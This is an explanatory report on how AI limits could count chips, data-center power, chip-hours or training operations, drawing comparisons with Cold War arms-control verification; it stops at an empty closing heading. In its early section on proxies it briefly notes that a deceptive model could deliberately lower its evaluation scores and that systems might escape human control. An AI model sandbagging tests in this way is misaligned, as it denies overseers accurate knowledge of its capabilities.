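# Chips, data-center power, chip-hours and training-run operations as units for limiting AI

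## What an AI limit can count: chips, power, chip-hours and operations

Most proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence work through hardware, because modern AI systems require very large calculations that need specialized chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. A treaty, a statute or an agreement between companies can cap the number of chips an actor holds, the electrical power of its data centers, the hours its chips spend working, or the arithmetic operations used to train one model. Simple arithmetic converts each unit into the others, given a few assumptions, and much of the difficulty in drafting a limit comes from those assumptions.

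### Why an agreement counts a proxy

People who want to limit AI want to prevent systems that could help design a pathogen, break into computer networks or escape human control. A rule that simply forbade building such systems would be hard to apply in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that evaluators can test a model's capabilities only during and after its development, and that earlier forecasts are unreliable, with forecasters disagreeing widely. Tests on a finished model have problems too, because it is hard to show that a capability is absent, small changes in wording can change the result, and a developer (or a deceptive model) can deliberately lower the score. By contrast, developers plan the amount of computation carefully before they start, because it costs them so much money.

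So the drafters use a proxy, something they can count in place of what they want to restrain. They could pick inputs other than hardware, since models also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people. But data, code and finished models are files, which anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Once code is public, an inspector can't meaningfully count the copies. Skill is hard to quantify, and civil liberties rightly restrict what governments may do about people. A chip is different because its capacity is finite, and nobody else can use the capacity that one actor is using.

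Researchers disagree about how far to rely on training computation as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler argue that more computation in training goes with lower error, lower error with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, they would use the amount of computation only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to ban training above a certain amount of computation. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set the limit low. A ban depends on the proxy much more than a filter does, because a filter set at the wrong level causes needless paperwork or a missed review, while a ban set at the wrong level forbids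 harmless models or permits dangerous ones.

### The vocabulary, and four kinds of quantity

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia or Google's TPU. Training makes a model by passing a huge body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. A cluster is a set of chips connected well enough to work on one training run. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question. One answer takes far less computation than training, but models give many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite 2021 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90% of the AI work on those companies' hardware or services.

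A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a total in FLOP is an amount of computation. FLOP/s, with the slash, is operations per second, the speed of a chip or cluster. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s is like the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

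Chips are a stock. An inspector can count them on a given day, and the count gives what their owner *could* compute, whatever the owner actually does with them. (Because chips differ in speed, a count needs a common scale, such as H100-equivalents or the US export-control measure called total processing performance.)

Power is the rate at which a site can draw electricity, which roughly determines how many chips it can run at once. Facility power is the total, including cooling, and IT power is the part that reaches the computers.

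Chip-hours measure accumulated use, with one chip-hour equal to one accelerator in use for one hour. A thousand chips running for an hour therefore use as many chip-hours as one chip running for a thousand hours. Training and inference both use chip-hours, so whoever sets a cap has to specify whether it covers both.

A FLOP count covers a single training run, so someone has to decide where the run begins and ends. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists, that most estimates cover only the last big run and leave out earlier tests and later fine-tuning, and that the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

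Inspectors can check chips and power capacity even when the machines are idle. They can't determine chip-hours or FLOP by looking at the hardware after a run, so they need meters or trustworthy records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) made an early proposal that software on the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chips' memory, which inspectors could later check against the developer's account of the run.

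### Two identities

Training computation follows from the hardware and the time it ran:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the same formula as one of two ways to estimate the computation used to train a model. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves on a real workload. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public databases on AI, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50% on its methods page, *Estimation*. The page's worked example is an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

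The other method counts operations from the model's design instead of the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, the total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and four more for the learning step that follows. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't have to guess utilization. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, but an inspector who can see only the machines has to use the hardware formula.

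Power has its own identity:

**facility power = chips × watts per chip × server overhead × cooling and supply overhead**

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, compared with 5.6 kW for the chips alone, because it also powers other components. Epoch AI therefore multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for the server. It then multiplies by the data center's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity the data center uses to the part that reaches the computers. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures, so a 700-watt chip needs about 1.4 kW at the level of the facility. The 1.08 may be a little low for an ordinary site, since Epoch AI's *Estimation* page cites an average of 1.14 for GPU clusters at specialized AI data centers in 2023.

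### One training run in all four units

Suppose a training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the run behind Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's run as the largest known, though developers now publish little about their training runs, so larger ones may have gone unreported. Suppose also that the chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, and run at 40% utilization for 100 days, and that each needs 1.4 kW.

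At 40% utilization, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours. To finish in a hundred days (2,400 hours), the developer needs about 145,000 chips, which need about 200 MW at 1.4 kW each.

Now let the same run take 200 days.

| Unit | Kind of quantity | Run of 100 days | Run of 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
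| Training operations | single event | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | accumulated use | about 350 million | about 350 million |
| Chips | stock | about 145,000 | about 72,000 |
| Facility power | rate of supply | about 200 MW | about 100 MW |

Doubling the duration of a training run halves the chips and power it needs but doesn't change the chip-hours or the FLOP. A cap on chips or power therefore limits how fast a developer can train a model of a given size, and it limits the size only if something else limits the time. A very low cap would make this run impractical, since a thousand such chips would need about 40 years to finish it, but a developer held to half the chips would finish only 100 days later. Anyone who wants to convert a ceiling in FLOP into a ceiling in chips has to guess the longest run they need to worry about, and the accuracy of the chip ceiling depends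 on that guess.

The figures also depend on other assumptions, such as utilization. At 30% utilization, the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 460 million chip-hours, 193,000 chips and 270 MW; at 50%, it takes about 280 million chip-hours, 116,000 chips and 160 MW. An efficient developer can therefore do more training under a hardware cap than an inefficient one, whereas a cap in FLOP allows both the same number of operations.

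Grok 4 allows a rough check of the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. Those chip-hours are well below 350 million and, for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, imply a utilization of about 56%, which is higher than Epoch AI's own typical range. Arithmetic on shorter numbers, which runs faster, could explain some of the gap. So could errors in the estimates, which rely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls often vague. The power factors also differ. For this site, Epoch AI assumes overheads of 2.03 and 1.2, which bring peak power to 1.7 kW per chip, and assumes that the average draw in training is about three quarters of the peak. At 1.7 kW per chip, the example above would need nearly 250 MW. The conversion is good enough for estimating orders of magnitude and comparing units, but not for a legal text that needs it to be accurate to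 within 20%.

### Why computing hardware looks governable

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power has four useful properties. They scored it high on all four, and scored data, algorithms and talent high on none. (The scores are the authors' own judgement.)

Data-center power use is detectable. Their example was an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s, whose servers alone would draw more than 25 MW. The 100-day run above would need eight times that. They conceded that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

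Chips are excludable because whoever physically holds one can cut others off from it. This includes rented chips, since the cloud company that owns them can end a customer's access.

Hardware is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and read their specifications. But the four units differ in how easy they are to measure. Counting the chips in a hall is much easier than estimating from outside how many operations went into a finished model. In Epoch AI's database, even the best confidence grade means only that the figure is probably within a factor of three of the true value. The grade for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 allows for an error of up to a factor of 31.

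Few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the design market for data-center GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that ASML is still alone in its market, that TSMC still makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Design is less concentrated. Nvidia's share of the GPU market excludes Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the quarter before. A register of chips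 that relied on Nvidia's sales records would now miss a great many.

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) expected these advantages to erode. They warned that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the resources needed to reach a given capability, and that smaller, cheaper projects are harder to detect and shut out. Koopmanschap and Barten think that at lower thresholds the search for undeclared chips would fail first, while monitoring chips at known sites and tracking new ones from the factory should still work.

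## How to judge a unit, and what missile launchers and flight tests teach

Whoever writes a limit on AI has to choose between chips, power, chip-hours and FLOP. The choice should depend on how easy the unit is to count, whether rivals can check the count, how closely the unit relates to the danger, and whether a determined party can get around the limit. American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem with nuclear weapons. Two of the things they restricted, missile launchers and missile flight tests, resemble chips and training runs closely enough for a careful comparison.

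### Three tests for a unit

Observability concerns who can see a thing and whether they need permission. A state can use its own satellites, radars and spies without a rival's consent, but it needs that consent for inspections and shared records. A drafter should therefore ask whether a rival can measure the unit without help, and how accurately. If the rival needs help, the drafter should ask what else its inspectors would learn. The drafter should also ask whether the activity leaves a trace or has to be watched as it happens, and how often lawful activity would look like a violation.

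A unit correlates with the danger if more of it brings more of whatever the parties fear. The parties can ask how much more dangerous a party becomes when it doubles its count, whether two parties with equal counts could pose very different dangers, and how quickly the relationship between count and danger will change. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, report that the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition database, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a limit on computation left unchanged for three years would allow a developer to achieve results that had required sixteen times as much computation when the limit was written.

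To test whether a unit can be gamed, a drafter can look for the easiest way to get the dangerous thing while keeping the count under the limit, then ask how much time, money or performance that would take and whether it would even be illegal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) separates three evasions that people tend to lump together. Hiding a cluster is a detection problem, and splitting a training run among several firms or countries is an accounting problem. The third is using better algorithms, which change what a permitted amount of computation can achieve, and adding inspectors would not help with that.

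### Launchers

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of ballistic missiles, with inspectors on the ground to check. The Soviet Union refused. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 without inspectors, partly because the negotiators changed the unit. They limited launchers, meaning silos and the tubes on submarines, because these were much easier to see by satellite than the missiles themselves.

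Two papers explain what had changed since 1964. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) credits better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) puts more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet military and space programs shared boosters and launch sites, so even a perfect photograph might not have shown which program a rocket belonged to. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The disagreement matters for AI because a data center that trains models looks much like one that runs them for customers. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, sharper sensors alone won't be enough to tell the two apart.

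Launchers were easy to see, but they became a poor measure of danger once one missile could carry several warheads. In the early 1970s the United States began replacing single-warhead missiles with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each. It eventually did this in 550 silos, raising the number of warheads in them from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, tried to fix this with a separate, lower ceiling that covered every launcher for any type of missile a side had tested with multiple warheads.

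Negotiators often accepted this sort of mismatch to get a rule they could check. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, though the worry was the nuclear warheads on them. The broader rule also caught conventional missiles, but inspectors could check it without looking inside a missile to see what kind of warhead it carried.

### Flight tests

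A flight test is an event that the other side can observe. The missile travels thousands of kilometers in the open, where radars can follow its trajectory and count the objects it releases. Listening stations can also record its telemetry, the measurements it radios back to its engineers. Since no military wants to rely on a missile that has never flown, a limit on tests also restrains new designs.

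SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and it barred each side from testing existing types with more warheads than they had already carried. It also forbade encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification.

This still left room for argument. A missile counted as a new type if, among other things, its throw-weight (roughly, the weight it could deliver) differed from an existing missile's by more than 5%. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden second new type, the SS-25, which the Soviets called a permitted modernization of an older missile. Much of the dispute was about that 5%, and Soviet encryption made it harder to settle. Drafters can expect similar disputes if they set a margin finer than observers can measure.

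### Chips compared with launchers

Chips, like launchers, are stocks of capacity. A silo can hold one warhead or several, and a chip can work on a weather forecast or a dangerous model. But the comparison has three problems.

Missile silos have no commercial use, so any silo a satellite finds is military. But most AI chips do commercial work, which makes a low ceiling expensive and lets a violator hide among a large stock of lawful chips. The example run in the previous section needed about 145,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

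Chips are also easy to move. Silos are fixed in place, whereas a truck can carry away a load of servers overnight. In this respect chips are more like the missiles eliminated by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which needed inspectors because mobile launchers could move at night and evade satellites. However, a few stray chips are much less dangerous than a few stray nuclear missiles. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on large-scale computing could work even if some chips evaded them, because a violator would still have to assemble a great many. A large data center is therefore more comparable to a silo than a chip is.

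Chips improve with every generation. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has about eight times the peak speed of its V100, from 2017, so a country that replaced its V100s with H100s under a cap on the number of chips would have gained that speed without changing its count. That is a bigger jump than Minuteman III's, which only tripled the warheads per silo, and chip designers bring out a new generation every couple of years. A limit on the stock of chips therefore has to weight them by capacity.

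### Training runs compared with flight tests

A training run, like a flight test, is a step that developers can't skip when they create a new design. Daley calls a large run a reasonably visible industrial event, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Limiting runs could therefore hold back new models, as limits on flight tests held back new missiles.

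Unlike a missile flight test, a training run has no trajectory for radar to track. It happens inside a data center that may have been used for other work the week before. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and added that the inputs are general-purpose and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Anthropic makes the Claude models and would itself be subject to such limits. Its point about concealment is more convincing for the run than for the site, because a 200 MW data center is hard to hide, but a forbidden run inside a permitted one could be very hard to detect from outside.

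Training runs also have no natural equivalent of missile telemetry. A missile in a flight test has to radio its measurements back to the testers, so SALT II only had to stop the parties from scrambling them. The closest thing a training run has is its logs and saved copies of the model, which stay on the developer's machines unless an agreement requires the developer to hand them over.

The biggest difference between flight tests and training runs is what they produce. A successful flight test gives a state knowledge, but the state must then spend years building missiles, which gives its rivals time to respond. A successful training run produces a finished model, which anyone with the file can copy. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempts to restrict access. Daley argues that if inspectors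 detect a run only after someone has copied the model, they gain information, but too late for it to serve as a warning. They need to detect a forbidden run while it is still going.

The differences above support the conclusion that an AI agreement would need more cooperation from the parties than SALT did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further than those differences warrant by calling any use of count-and-cap verification for AI a "category error".

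### Underground explosions and the 150-kiloton limit

An underground nuclear test in some ways resembles a training run more closely than a missile flight does. Both happen out of sight, so outsiders have to infer them from side effects. Underground explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, and in the early 1960s seismologists couldn't always tell them apart.

This was one of the obstacles to a complete ban on nuclear testing. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Neither number came from seismology. Suppose a year brought a hundred suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test. Inspecting three at random would have a 3% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have a 7% chance. Real inspectors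 would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but seismology couldn't determine how much remaining doubt either government should accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

The parties to a limit on training would face similar questions about how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that compliance can't be verified, as opponents of the test ban did. Engineers can estimate the chance of catching a given violation, but governments have to decide what chance is good enough.

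The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the nearest precedent for a cap on training FLOP, because it also limited the size of an event. It prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The state that set off the bomb had a good idea of the yield, but its rival had to estimate it from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the local rock. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada tests to a Soviet test could overestimate its yield about threefold. American experts disagreed about how much to correct for this, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

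Better access helped settle the matter. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a nearby cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread from the bomb. A new protocol then gave each side the right to take such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

Outside estimates of training computation have similar errors. Even those with Epoch AI's best confidence grade can be off by a factor of three. An inspectorate that relied on such estimates couldn't confidently accuse a developer of exceeding a limit by 50%. The 1974 negotiators dealt with small errors by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, and a FLOP limit would probably need a similar allowance.

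The test ban was also fairly easy to get around. The United States developed the W88 warhead, with a yield of about 475 kilotons, while observing the 150-kiloton limit, because designers could test at reduced yield and calculate how the warhead would perform at full yield. AI developers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, but they still have to train the large model to have it. In this respect, a limit on FLOP may be more restrictive than the limit on yield was.

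### What inspectors learn besides compliance

More inspection would seem to solve most of these problems, and Coe and Vaynman's paper is an attempt to explain why states so often refuse it. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches from outside. An agreement without inspectors can hold only if

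**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k**

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that hasn't succeeded. S is the total benefit to both sides of having the agreement rather than none. W is the value to the cheater of having armed, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheater could lose multiplied by its chance of losing it, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

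Inspectors raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive, but they may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. So there is a minimum amount of monitoring, below which a state gains by cheating, and a maximum, above which the agreement is no longer safe for the inspected state. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme will work.

Two of the model's assumptions are optimistic when applied to AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watcher never raises a false alarm. They note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, and these seem likely with so much lawful training. Coe and Vaynman also assume that when secret arming succeeds, everyone learns of it immediately, because the newly armed state wants to use its bargaining power. A developer might instead keep a new model secret, in which case the standalone λ on the left side drops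 out and the agreement depends entirely on catching the run in progress.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. They failed to limit military aircraft, which came from the same factories as civilian ones. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

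The INF negotiators solved this problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside. The negotiators settled on a sensor at the factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one.

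Vaynman and Volpe classify weapons technologies by how easily others can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. They find that agreements nearly always fail when the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons. They expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable challenges. But their data cover weapons and weapon platforms and exclude components such as microprocessors, so their evidence bears only indirectly on limits on chips.

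Daley puts large AI clusters somewhere in the middle, because the buildings are visible but the same machines may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector who examined chip inventories, network traffic and the training work could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the systems collected. He admits nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

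The choice of unit affects how much a party has to reveal. Power and chip counts reveal the least, and the records needed to count chip-hours reveal more. To check the FLOP in one training run, inspectors may also need to know what the chips were computing, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

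## Converting different accelerators into one number

A cap on chips or chip-hours has to weight each chip by its capacity, even within a single product line. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65% because the mix shifted to more powerful ones.

To convert chips into a common unit, drafters pick a reference chip, a number format and a measure of performance, either the peak speed on the specification sheet or the speed a chip achieves in a test. They divide each chip's speed by the reference chip's speed, multiply by the number of such chips and add up the results. If Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, then 1,000 H100s and 1,000 TPUv7s come to 3,300 H100-equivalents. For some chips, the choice of number format alone changes the result by a factor of two or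 three.

### Number formats

A 16-bit number has 16 binary digits. Longer numbers are more precise but take more memory and need more circuitry to multiply. AI developers have been moving to shorter numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*. On many chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 156 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format designed for AI, 312 trillion in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in an 8-bit format.

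A chip's speed therefore means little without the number format. The H100's eightfold advantage over the V100 is for 16-bit arithmetic. The V100's matrix circuits have no 8-bit mode, so a developer who moves from 16-bit work on V100s to 8-bit work on H100s gets about 16 times the speed.

Epoch AI's newsletter reports that new formats took three to four years to be widely adopted in past cycles. An agreement that names a format would need a review at least that often.

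### Total processing performance

US export controls avoid choosing a format by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The result is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chip makers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the peak speed on the specification sheet. The H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic it can perform about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same score. When a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

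A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, uses the same formula and sets one H100-equivalent at 15,840 TPP. Dividing by that number converts any limit in TPP into H100s. A limit of 12 million TPP is just over 750 H100s. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. (Divyansh Kaushik, an adviser quoted in the Khaleej Times, gave nearly the same figure.)

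US officials already use TPP as a running total in export controls. *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The bureau's regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, also require applicants for AI chip licenses to state the total TPP of each item they want to export. So companies can evidently calculate these totals, at least for chips with published specifications.

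### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's sales database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses a simpler unit. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that major developers now use it widely for both training and inference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead measures clusters by their 16-bit speed. Epoch AI says the choice usually doesn't matter, because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed.

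The H100 is becoming an old chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. Its age isn't a problem if the agreement states the reference speed as a number. Writing only "H100" is a worse problem, because Nvidia sold several versions. The version that fits an ordinary expansion slot has a peak of about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly three quarters of the speed of the version in the large servers.

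### How the format changes the ranking

The table below compares the H100 with six newer chips. Speeds are peak trillions of operations per second, without any credit for sparsity (explained below), and most come from the manufacturers. Published specifications for Huawei's Ascend 910C vary, so the table uses the most often quoted 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes the chip's 8-bit speed is about twice as high, and the table follows it. The TPP column takes the highest score from the three formats shown. The last three columns give each chip's value in H100s under each format, using the 8-bit speed where a chip has no 4-bit mode.

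| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP | H100s (16-bit) | H100s (8-bit) | H100s (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,980 | none | 15,840 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 (in a GB300 system) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,520 | 5,030 | 10,070 | 40,300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,310 | 4,610 | none | 36,900 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
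| Amazon Trainium3 | 670 | 2,520 | 2,520 | 20,100 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 670 | 1,300 | none | 10,700 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 | none | 12,800 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Huawei chip is faster than Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 in 16-bit arithmetic, but Trainium3 is much faster than the Huawei chip in 8-bit arithmetic. If Amazon replaced every Trainium2 with a Trainium3, its 16-bit total would stay the same while its 8-bit total would nearly double. The Nvidia and AMD chips are equally fast in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic.

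These differences affect policy arguments. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, measured in TPP. The ratio in the table is 4.7, but only because the B300's score of 60,000 is based on its 4-bit speed. At 8-bit speeds, the ratio is about three. McGuire also says that TPP comparisons leave out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. That is true of chips like the H100, whose TPP is about the same at lower precision, but the B300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, which raises its TPP by half.

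A drafter who uses TPP therefore still has to make some choices about formats. AMD's chip also has a 6-bit mode, which runs as fast as its 4-bit mode. Multiplying 10,070 by 6 instead of 4 would raise its TPP from 40,300 to about 60,400. An agreement should list the formats that count and specify how to add new ones.

The draft treaty has a similar ambiguity. It defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 15,840 TPP. The two are the same for an H100, but a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s by the first definition and 3.8 by the second. The treaty would control any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and measures clusters by their total TPP, so an owner could keep at most four B300s outside the rules. Under the 16-bit definition, the limit would be six.

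Under the treaty, developers would count either the actual operations in a training run or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This most naturally means that an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation counts as two, so a developer couldn't fit more operations into a FLOP allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The rule is stricter than TPP, which gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

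### Peak speed or achieved speed

Some chips fall further short of their peak performance than others. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's TPP. Under a TPP limit, 100,000 of these chips would count as about 80,000 H100s but do the work of 60,000.

Chips can also be compared by their measured performance, but the ranking may change from one job to another, because the result depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests that the chip processes together. Companies also prepare for tests. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a benchmark of inference speed, warns that participants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the test, so the results don't reflect real performance.

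Under a cap based on measured speed, owners would want their chips to score badly, and it is much easier to make a chip run slowly than to make it run fast. An owner could also exceed the limit without buying any chips, because its engineers had improved their software. Peak speed avoids both problems. It overstates what a chip will do, but it gives an upper bound that inspectors can calculate without seeing anyone's software. That makes it the better choice for a legal limit, even though owners of chips with poor software will have a fair complaint.

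Inspectors may still have trouble establishing a chip's peak speed. Published figures for Huawei's 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, Epoch AI found reports of 512 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 345 trillion in 16-bit. The 8-bit figure makes the chip equivalent to 0.26 H100s, and the 16-bit figure makes it equivalent to 0.35. Epoch AI uses the lower value for its estimates, and a government trying to stay under a cap would want inspectors to do the same. Inspectors could settle the matter by running large matrix multiplications on a few sample chips, if they could make sure nobody had slowed the chips down first.

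### Sparsity, and chips with several dies

Many specification sheets give a second, higher speed for calculations with sparsity. If a model's numbers include enough zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip multiplying by them. With two zeros in every group of four numbers, an H100 can in theory work twice as fast, so Nvidia also advertises about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An official who used that figure in the TPP formula would get 31,700 instead of 15,840.

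Both the US rules and the draft treaty use the lower speed, the one for dense matrices. This is sensible, because developers usually can't make half the numbers in a large training run zero. If they learned how, the dense figure would undercount their capacity, and the parties would have to revisit the rule.

Chips can also be double-counted because manufacturers increasingly put two or more dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, in one package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies and that each package holds two, so customers had received 3 million of what most people would call chips. Under a treaty that allowed "100,000 GPUs", a party that counted packages could have twice as much hardware as one that counted dies. A limit in TPP avoids this because the total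 is the same whether an inspector counts the two dies separately or as one chip.

### Chips built around other operations

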